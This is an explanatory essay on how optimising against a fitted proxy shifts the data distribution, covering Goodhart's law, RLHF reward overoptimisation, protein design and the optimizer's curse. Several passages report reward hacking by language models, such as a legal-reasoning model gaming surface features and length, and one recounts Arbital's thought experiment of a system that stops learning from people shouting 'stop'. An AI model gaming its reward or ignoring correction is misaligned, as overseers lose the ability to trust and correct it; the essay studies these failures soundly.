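# How optimisers shift the distribution they were trained on

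## How an optimiser changes the distribution it learned from

In machine learning and statistics, distribution shift means a difference between the distribution of data a system learned from and the distribution it is later applied to. For example, a bank may fit a rule to past borrowers and apply it to new ones who differ from them. Or a company may train a language model to score well on some measure of quality, and the model starts to write answers unlike any used to build the measure. Optimising against a fitted rule can cause distribution shift, although the standard account attributes the shift to outside causes. An optimiser is any person or procedure that looks for high scores, such as a training algorithm, a lender working down a ranked list, or an applicant who knows what the lender counts. Searching hard for high scores changes which cases turn up, and it can also change how well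 a high score indicates what it was meant to measure.

Suppose a system observes an input x and has to predict an outcome y. P(x) is how often each input turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Their product is the joint distribution. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distributions behind the training data and the test data, so a shift means that P(x), P(y|x) or both have changed. A change in P(x) is called covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) is called concept shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates both with a news recommender. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, which changes the audience, P(x). A reader who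 has seen a fake story tends to find it more accurate afterwards and presumably clicks on more stories like it, which changes P(y|x) for that reader.

The data-generating process is the mechanism in the world, people included, that produces the inputs and outcomes. It can change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The predictor didn't cause the snow, so the shift is exogenous. They contrast this with a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake, the predicted crashes don't happen, and the data change because of the predictions. They call this auto-induced shift and note that it isn't bad in itself, since the warning system is meant to reduce crashes.

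Whether the snow counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on the predictor's inputs. If road surface is one of them, a rare x has become common, and the true risk on a snowy road may be unchanged but badly estimated. If the inputs are only speed and traffic, the same speed now carries a higher risk, so P(y|x) has changed. The same ambiguity arises whenever people respond to a rule.

### The lender's cut-off

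Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom it funded. Of these, 500 had at least ten on-time payments on file, and 90% of them repaid. The other 500 had fewer, and 60% of them repaid. The lender then publishes a rule that anyone with at least ten on-time payments gets a loan.

Next year's 1,000 applicants are the same mix of people, except that they have read the rule. Of the 500 who would have fallen short, 200 find an easy way to reach ten, such as splitting one phone bill into several small payments. This doesn't make them any more likely to repay.

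| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with ten or more payments | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, would repay | 450 (90%) | 570 (81%) |
| Applicants with fewer than ten | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, would repay | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| All applicants who would repay | 750 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |

The 570 is the original 450 plus 60% of the 200 newcomers. In the lender's measurements, P(x) has changed because 70% of applicants now clear the bar, up from 50%, and P(y|x) has changed because those who clear it now have an 81% chance of repaying. Yet the population is just as creditworthy as before. If the lender could have recorded the habits that the payment count stood for, it would have found no shift.

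Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, build a similar formal model. The same equation relates people's true features to their outcomes in the past and future cohorts. The past data are unmanipulated, but future applicants can inflate a feature by an amount $a$ at a cost of $ca^2/2$. If the published weight on the feature is $β$, the applicant's best choice is $a = β/c$, and the prediction is too high by $β^2/c$. Applicants therefore inflate a feature most when the rule weights it heavily and it is easy to fake. In this version of the model everybody inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can remove the whole error by subtracting a constant from every prediction. The lender can't do this, because 200 of its 700 qualifying applicants have inflated their count and 500 have not, and its files don't show which are which.

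If a lender keeps its rule secret, applicants don't change their behaviour to meet it. The lender funds the 500 applicants with ten or more payments, and 90% repay, the same rate as in the records. The distribution still shifts, because everyone in the loan book has at least ten payments and only half the pool did. But P(y|x) hasn't changed, so the prediction holds. It becomes unreliable only if the lender selects more strictly than its records allow. The lender might rank applicants by a noisy score and fund only the top few, or require sixty payments when the records include hardly anyone with that many.

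A different problem arises when a lender sees outcomes only for the people it funds. After publication it makes 700 loans, of which 570 are repaid, and learns nothing about the 300 applicants it turned away. The 81% repayment rate could mean that 200 low-risk-looking applicants gamed the count, or that a recession lowered every qualifying borrower's chance of repaying from 90% to 81%. The recession would be an exogenous shift and would call for a different remedy. Liu and colleagues class unrepresentative training data of this sort under selection bias. A standard correction, importance reweighting, multiplies each case by the ratio of its probability in the population of interest to its probability in the sample. Refused applicants have zero probability of appearing in the sample, so the ratio is undefined and reweighting the borrowers can't make up for the missing applicants.

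### Proxies, pressure and distance

The payment count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the lender optimises in place of its true objective, getting repaid. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, represents increasing pressure by keeping only the top share α of candidates by proxy score and letting α shrink towards zero. In machine learning, pressure rises when a developer draws more samples and keeps the best, trains for longer, or weakens any penalty that holds the system back. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) distinguishes this pressure from the evaluator, since two systems can share one evaluator and differ only in how aggressively they search against it.

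The base policy is the model or behaviour from which optimisation starts. For a language model, this is usually the model before the current round of training, and for the lender, it is funding everybody. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, and it can be measured by comparison with the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a usable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. It defines reward hacking more precisely, as what occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

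By that standard, the lender has not been hacked. The proxy is weaker, since the correlation between clearing the cut-off and repaying falls from 0.35 to 0.23, but 81% of the lender's loans are still repaid, compared with 75% if it funded everyone. If all 500 of the weaker applicants had reached ten payments, the cut-off would have let everyone through and the repayment rate would have returned to 75%. The rate would fall below 75% only if the rule did something worse, such as attracting bad borrowers who would not otherwise have applied. A proxy can therefore lose much of its value without meeting this definition of hacking.

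Distance from the base policy needs a measure too, and the usual choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts weight on things that were rare under Q. In the secretive lender's loan book everybody has ten payments, against half of the original pool, so the divergence on that feature is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For the lender that published its rule the figure is exactly the same, because everybody in its loan book has ten payments as well. One book repays at 90% and the other at 81%.

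Designers limit optimisation by penalising distance from a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty that depends on how far the optimised policy has shifted from the reference policy and how well the proxy correlated with the true reward before optimisation.

When nothing constrains the optimiser, a proxy reward can rise a long way without any improvement in the goal it stands for. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained against a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. On 84 held-out cases, all of those features had moved in the direction the proxy favoured, and length accounted for much of the shift. The distribution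 that shifted was the model's own output, and nobody outside the system was responding to it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, the usual name for this family of failures, comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, where he was asked to estimate how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. According to *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), the relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending. If the demand for money was predictable and fell as interest rates rose, interest rates alone could replace the limits. The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and Goodhart's equation broke down within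 a couple of years of his estimating it. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, describes the experience of running the new system as troublesome and at times unhappy.

In that 1975 paper, Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later called the remark a jocular footnote, and the British episode alone is weak evidence for it. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart attributed most of it to the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. He had been struck by a pattern across countries. Money-demand equations became less reliable in most developed economies in those years, but the one that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the definition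 of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank of England had not chosen, continued to work.

The version most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularised. It is a looser claim, and it runs together several things that can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, pull them apart. They speak of a "regulator", meaning whoever is optimising, and distinguish four mechanisms:

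- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error in the proxy's favour.
- Extremal: selection pushes towards extreme cases, where the relationship that held among ordinary ones no longer does.
- Causal: the regulator acts on the world to raise the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy.

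The published cut-off is an example of the adversarial variant. A lender that requires sixty payments when its records stop well short of that risks the extremal variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant say can arise in two ways. The lender's fitted curve may be too simple, good enough in the middle and wrong further out. Or a different process may govern the far region. Wind speed, for example, relates to height in one way below the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it. Their example of the causal variant is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. A lender would do the equivalent by enrolling every applicant in automatic payments, so that everybody has ten on file without cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together and that their categories do not match what Goodhart was originally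 discussing.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact proxy, but how much harm it does depends on the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as the bar on the proxy rises without limit. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has three times the variance of the discrepancy, cases that clear a very high bar *m* average about three quarters of *m* on the goal. The shortfall keeps growing as the bar rises, but so does the goal, so stricter selection still helps. Meanwhile, the correlation between proxy and goal *among the cases that clear the bar* falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in that correlation, so an effect that meets their definition can be harmless.

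If the discrepancy instead has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and the goal has a light tail, an extreme proxy score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how, as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, selecting harder first becomes useless and eventually does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. They built in a link between large errors and poor cases, so the case proves that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. They call for empirical work on which real tasks have heavy tails.

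*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* takes the literature's shared finding to be that the gap widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy. That seems right for the regressional variant, but it fits the lender less well. The payment count was a good proxy the day before publication, and it stopped being one because of the applicants, 200 of whom could cheaply reach a count of ten.

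### Four accounts and three questions

There are four competing explanations for why optimisation makes a fitted rule less reliable. The first is that optimisation takes the system outside the range its data covered, where the proxy's scores are unreliable. The second is that the proxy was already wrong in places within that range, and a search for high scores finds those places. The third is that people and markets change in response to the rule once someone applies it, which economists call the Lucas critique. The fourth is that a learner may itself gain from causing the shift, because some populations are easier to predict than others. Krueger and colleagues turned this last possibility into a research programme.

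These explanations differ on whether distance from the training data predicts the damage. It should if leaving the data causes the damage. But if the errors were already there, or if applicants respond to the rule, a small move can do a lot of damage. The lender's two loan books are the same measured distance from the training data but have different results.

Whether retraining on fresh data repairs the shift depends on what caused it. New data can fill in a region that nobody had explored. But applicants who adapted to one rule can adapt to its replacement, and a learner that gains from shifting its own data has another chance to do so with each round of retraining.

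More capable systems could make the problem worse, since a stronger search finds more of a proxy's errors, just as a cleverer applicant finds easier ways to reach ten payments. But greater capability may also produce a better proxy, with fewer errors to find. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an essay that followed his paper with Garrabrant, Manheim treats the regressional and extremal variants as mistakes of over-optimisation that caution can largely contain. He worries more about the causal variant, and predicts that causal mistakes will show up when systems act freely in the wider world, not in the limited tests beforehand.

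## The view that optimisation leaves the range of the training data

A proxy is usually accurate on cases like the ones its designer fitted it to, but the fitting does little to control its scores on other cases. An optimiser searches for the case with the highest score, even if that case is unlike any in the data. If it is, the designer is relying on a score from a part of the proxy's range that was never checked against data.

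Suppose the true value of a design is x − x²/20, where x is a setting such as the thickness of a part. The value climbs to 5 at x = 10 and falls back to 0 at x = 20. An engineer has evenly spread measurements only for settings between 0 and 4, where the curve is nearly straight, and fits the least-squares line 0.8x + 0.13. Within that range, the line explains over 99% of the variation and is off by at most 0.13.

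| Setting x | Value the line predicts | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.80 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 8.13 | 5.00 | 3.13 |
| 16 | 12.93 | 3.20 | 9.73 |
| 20 | 16.13 | 0.00 | 16.13 |

The line keeps rising, so maximising it leads to the largest available setting. If the limit is 20, the engineer expects about 16 and gets 0. Testing the line on measurements left out of the fit wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those also lie between 0 and 4.

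Leaving the range of the data isn't harmful in itself. The true value keeps improving up to x = 10, and every setting from 4 to 16 is at least as good as the best one the engineer measured. But the fitted line doesn't show where to stop, and more measurements from the same range wouldn't change that. With unlimited data between 0 and 4, the best line is still 0.8x + 0.13. A line fitted to settings between 8 and 12 would be flat, at about 4.93, so it would predict no gain from going further.

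The engineer could also have avoided the failure by fitting a curve of the right form, since exact measurements at three settings determine a quadratic everywhere, including at x = 20. So moving away from the data causes the failure only if the model has the wrong form or the measurements are too few or too noisy to reveal the slight bend.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

Language models can run into the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample pairs of answers from the base policy, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that the reward model's scores become less accurate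 during training because the language model's answers stop resembling those in the comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. The setting that best fits the base policy's answers then generally differs from the one that best fits a later policy's answers, and even unlimited comparisons of the base policy's answers don't remove the difference. They call this covariate shift under model misspecification, a term that also describes the engineer's mistake.

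Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives an example in which raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can learn from this that length predicts preference, and the language model then learns to write needlessly long answers. Length predicted preference fairly well among the answers that raters compared, much as the straight line was fairly accurate between 0 and 4.

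### How pressure moves probability to rare outputs

Developers usually limit the move by penalising KL divergence from the base policy. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base policy gives to output y, π(y) for the new policy's probability, and r(y) for the proxy reward. Training then looks for the π that maximises

$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$.

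The second sum is the KL divergence. A larger β makes the penalty weaker, so β measures optimisation pressure. The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier c enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

$r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$.

Rearranged, the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) equals βr(y) plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials,

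$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$, where $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$.

The objective is concave, so this solution is the maximum. Zhao proves the same result but writes β for the penalty weight, which is 1/β here.

The optimal policy is therefore the base policy with every probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy score. An output that is very rare under the base policy can still become the most likely one if its score is high enough. Suppose a base policy writes ordinary answers 90% of the time, good answers 9.99% of the time and freak answers 0.01% of the time, with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The first two scores are correct, but freak answers are actually worth nothing.

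| β | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Freak answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 38.1% | 15.4% | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 84.8% | 4.50 | 0.26 |

Ten thousand sampled answers would include about one freak answer, so the designer would have almost no chance to correct its score. At β = 3, freak answers make up most of the output, and the true reward falls well below the base policy's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the general risk that an optimised policy will put its probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Good prediction on the old distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the new one.

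Zhao calls the resulting mismatch a reward-model generalisation gap. Let ℓ be the reward model's loss when it predicts which of two answers people prefer. As a difference, the gap is

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{optimised policy}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training policy}}[\ell]$,

where the training policy is the one that produced the comparisons. The table has a simple counterpart, with the average error in the score in place of ℓ. Under the base policy the average error is 0.0005 points. At β = 3 it is 4.24 points, although the reward model itself hasn't changed.

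The formula for π also limits how fast the error can grow. No output's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{\beta R}$, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest proxy scores (here 4), so the average error can't rise by more than that factor either. At β = 1 the factor is about 55, and the bound of 0.027 is close to the actual error of 0.023. At β = 3 the factor is about 163,000, and the bound is far larger than any possible error. If the optimised policy uses outputs to which the data-gathering policy gave zero probability, no finite factor limits the increase in their probability. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical paper on reward learning, notes that its regret guarantees also become vacuous when the relevant coverage coefficient is infinite.

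### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy available. In the example, the best policy writes only good answers and earns 2. An optimiser with no penalty would write only freak answers and earn 0, so its regret is 2, although the reward model's average error on the training distribution is only 0.0005. If freak answers were ten times rarer, the training error would be ten times smaller and the regret would still be 2. A 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues, subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret", is among the work that Ackermann and colleagues cite on overoptimisation as distribution shift.

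More data may not help either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this for a choice among four options whose rewards are linear in their features. When the comparisons are sampled in a certain way, a policy that takes the option with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it learns from. A policy that marks down uncertain options has a regret that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. This example rules out a general guarantee for the first method, but it does not show how often real problems are like this.

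### Evidence from protein design

Protein engineering is a good test of this view because a protein doesn't change its properties in response to the model that predicts them. An engineer measures some sequences, fits a model called a surrogate to predict a property such as brightness, and searches for sequences that the surrogate scores more highly.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this pattern feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. It has two conditions. First, the distribution of new inputs depends on the training data, because the designer chooses those inputs using a model fitted to the data, and a different training sample would have led to different designs. Second, P(y|x) stays the same, because the way a sequence was chosen doesn't affect how bright it is. In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs are independent of the training sample,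 as when a hospital applies a model to patients from another town. The lender with the published cut-off doesn't meet the second condition, because its applicants changed what ten payments implied about repayment.

Fannjiang and colleagues drew designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). This is the optimal policy derived above, with λ in place of β and a uniform base policy. For each design, they built a set of plausible fitness values that would contain the true one at least 90% of the time. The method keeps each candidate value that would make the surrogate's error on the design similar to its errors on measured proteins, with those errors weighted by how strongly the design procedure favours each protein. The set tends to be larger for designs further from the data. An infinite set means the method can't rule out any value.

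Their first test used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which another group had already measured. They trained a surrogate on as few as 96 of them. Raising λ to 4 or more produced many designs with a true fitness of around 1.5, whereas most of the training distribution scored below 0.5. But at λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training points, many of the intervals covered the whole range of fitness in the data set. For red fluorescence, predicted fitness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, designs became less likely to have intervals entirely above the fitness of a known parent protein.

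A second test used the outer shell, or capsid, of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. The surrogate was a neural network trained on about 7.5 million sequences, and the goal was a capsid that packages its genetic cargo properly. Almost no designs had infinite sets up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7. The designs' average true fitness kept rising with λ throughout. Fannjiang and colleagues needed measured fitness values for their designs, so they drew the designs from held-out sequences that already had labels. The test therefore couldn't include sequences outside the region the experiment had sampled.

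In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction by making the designs. The team, at Dyno Therapeutics, trained one surrogate to predict whether an AAV variant packages its cargo and another to predict how well it delivers that cargo into cells. They then searched for variants with higher predicted delivery, accepting only those with predicted packaging above a cut-off. The search ran for 15 rounds from each of nine starting sequences, and the team measured about 5,000 designs in the laboratory, including some from every round.

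Predicted delivery rose along the search path, as intended, but the surrogate's squared error also rose sharply, although it was low on a random held-out sample of the original data. In the later rounds, most of the designs failed to package, even though the surrogate had predicted that all of them would package. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to repeated extrapolation, in which errors propagate as the search moves away from the data.

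This is strong evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on designs, but weaker evidence that distance alone is responsible. Damani and colleagues also ran a simulation that used a protein-structure predictor in place of the laboratory. The surrogate ranked designs less accurately as they differed at more positions, which fits the account. But its ranking also got worse with more rounds of optimisation when the number of changed positions was fixed at ten. Some of that decline could come from the designs becoming more alike, which makes them harder to rank, but the search could also have been selecting for the surrogate's errors among designs at the same distance. True quality improved with further optimisation in this simulation, as it does for the engineer between x = 4 and x = 10.

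*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives theoretical support for this account, identifying the mismatch between training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error in this kind of search. It recommends training surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting their exact values, since optimisation depends mainly on which design is better. Ranking wouldn't help the engineer, though, because the fitted line already ranks every setting between 0 and 4 correctly, and its ranking goes wrong only beyond 10.

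### Remedies and their costs

If unfamiliar inputs cause the damage, a designer can lower their scores. This approach, called pessimism, comes largely from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes a simple version, which subtracts from each option's estimated reward an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of times the option appears in the data. Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.70 over 400 trials and another has 0.80 over four. With a penalty of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, their scores become 0.65 and 0.30, so the optimiser chooses the option with more trials.

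Pessimism stops a poorly tested option from winning through a lucky estimate. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) shows that the regret of a pessimistic policy depends only on how uncertain the estimate of the *best* policy is. This guarantee is limited, because *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism does about as well as the policies that the data cover well. If the best policy does something the data hardly include, a pessimistic method may never find it. An engineer who deducts more than 0.8 for each unit beyond x = 4 will stay at 4 and get 3.2, although x = 10 would give 5.

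Pessimism also requires a good estimate of uncertainty. *Iterative Data Smoothing* notes that exact confidence intervals for neural networks can be difficult and computationally demanding to calculate. A common substitute is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, but in the AAV experiment of Damani and colleagues this disagreement did not track the growing shift. Models of the same form can agree and all be wrong. For example, if the engineer fitted a line to each of ten sets of precise measurements, all ten lines would predict about 16 at x = 20.

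Damani and colleagues had more success with a classifier trained to tell the original sequences from the designed ones. If the classifier saw equal numbers of each and gives a sequence a probability ρ of being a design, ρ/(1 − ρ) estimates how many times as common that sequence is among the designs as in the training data. This ratio rose along the search path with the surrogate's error. Discarding the sequences with the highest ratios before choosing the 100 with the best predictions gave better selections than filtering by disagreement, and sometimes kept the best design in the set. The designer still has to choose a cut-off, and a loose one keeps non-functional designs.

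Other methods make the search or the surrogate more cautious. Conservative objective models, one of the baselines in *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026), penalise a surrogate during training for overestimating. But staying close to the data isn't enough in one of the paper's tasks, where the goal is to find strong binders and the supplied sequences all come from the bottom half of the range for binding strength.

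A KL penalty has the same drawback, and the designer has to choose its strength. In the table of freak answers, β = 1 and β = 2 give almost the same true reward, but a designer who sees only the proxy would prefer β = 3. Computing the penalty also introduces errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound with one term for sampling error, another for the reward model having learned from earlier policies' answers, and a third for estimating the KL divergence from samples and clipping it, as is commonly done.

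A designer can instead correct the proxy as the policy changes. Collecting new human comparisons would allow this but is slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the old ones. They use importance reweighting, which gives a comparison more weight if its two answers have become more probable under the current policy. A few comparisons can then dominate the fit. The sampling term in their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a doubling of the largest weight takes four times as many comparisons.

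In their language-model experiments, they compressed the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a millionfold increase in probability into a weight of about 1.014. They used a set-up from earlier research on overoptimisation (where the proxy score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls), with a large reward model in place of human judges. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, three rounds of their method raised the share of summaries that the reward model rated above a reference summary from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Gains on a chatbot task were only a few percentage points.

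Weights that close to one make it doubtful that reweighting produced most of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change alone, in a single run with the original reward model, and the share rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from the data while an uncorrected reward model scored its answers.

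## The view that the proxy was already wrong

Ackermann and colleagues' policy improved when it moved further from the data under an uncorrected reward model, so leaving the data can't always be the cause of the damage. A rival explanation is that the proxy contained errors from the start, some of them on ordinary outputs, and that choosing the highest-scoring output tends to select one whose score is too high. On this view, the shift is a symptom of these errors, since probability moves towards outputs that the proxy overrates.

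### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an analyst scores 100 options that are all worth exactly 0, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score averages about 2.5, so an analyst who picks that option expects about 2.5 and gets 0. The highest score averages about 1.5 with ten options and about 3.9 with 10,000. The gap between expected and actual value grows with the number of options, even though the errors come from the same distribution.

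Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts rank alternatives by estimated value. In their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, all three options have a true value of zero and the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because a clearly better option can rank first without a lucky estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their figures on this point in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern held.

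Their remedy, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to mark each estimate down before acting on it. Let the true values V be normal with mean μ and variance $σ_V^2$. The score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and normal with mean zero and variance $σ_X^2$. Once the analyst has seen a score u, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

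$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-μ)^2}{2σ_V^2} - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2σ_X^2}\right)$.

This is another normal density, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

$\frac{v-μ}{σ_V^2} = \frac{u-v}{σ_X^2}$.

Solving for v gives

$E[V \mid U=u] = μ + \frac{σ_V^2}{σ_V^2+σ_X^2}\,(u-μ)$.

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. For the 100 worthless options it is 0, so the formula reduces the winning score of 2.5 to 0. If the true values also had a standard deviation of 1, the fraction would be a half, and the winner of 100 would score about 3.5 and be worth about 1.8. Its value would fall well short of its score, but it would still be a very good choice, since an option picked at random is worth 0 on average.

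The analyst doesn't need to know the fraction beforehand. If the 100 scores vary no more than noise alone would make them, it must be close to zero. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of an overlapping article that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values in this way. (The other article, the post adds ruefully, has collected three citations in 20 years.)

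Discounting scores for noise doesn't change which option wins when every score is equally noisy, but it can when the noise varies. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. An analyst who knew the variances would discount the noisier estimates almost completely.

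But the analyst may have the variances wrong. Arbital points out that a search over enough options will tend to find where the prior or the variance estimates are mistaken, so optimisation can exploit errors in the correction too. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name Goodhart's Curse for this mixture of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. Hard optimisation of a proxy U for true values V tends to find outcomes where U exceeds V, even if U is unbiased over ordinary outcomes.

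Arbital argues that having the system treat U as an uncertain estimate and keep learning may not help, because the system converges on whatever formal target its designers wrote down, which may be the wrong one. In Arbital's thought experiment, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the system is unsure what brains contain, it takes people's protests as evidence. Later it scans a brain, concludes that brains want heroin most, and no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop". Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out when the curse applies.

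### Harm from familiar outputs

The winner of the 100 worthless options was no worse than the losers, so choosing it was disappointing but not harmful. Selection does harm only if the errors favour bad options.

Suppose 10% of a base model's answers are exploits, which the scorer wrongly ranks above every honest answer. A developer uses best-of-n sampling, drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the best score. The developer ends up with an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. The exploits are familiar, since 1,000 ordinary samples would include about 100 of them. Best-of-16 can multiply an answer's probability by at most 16, and here the factor is about 8. For the freak answers in the last section, the factor was about 8,500.

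*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) includes both kinds of error in one small model with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

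The base policy earns a true reward of 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rare outputs. Increasing n in best-of-n under proxy A first raises the true reward to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as output e is selected more often. Proxy B is accurate or nearly so on everything except the most common output, which it badly overrates, and best-of-n under it never improves the true reward. With only four samples, the developer gets output a 94% of the time, and the average proxy reward rises from 0.75 to 0.89 while the true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

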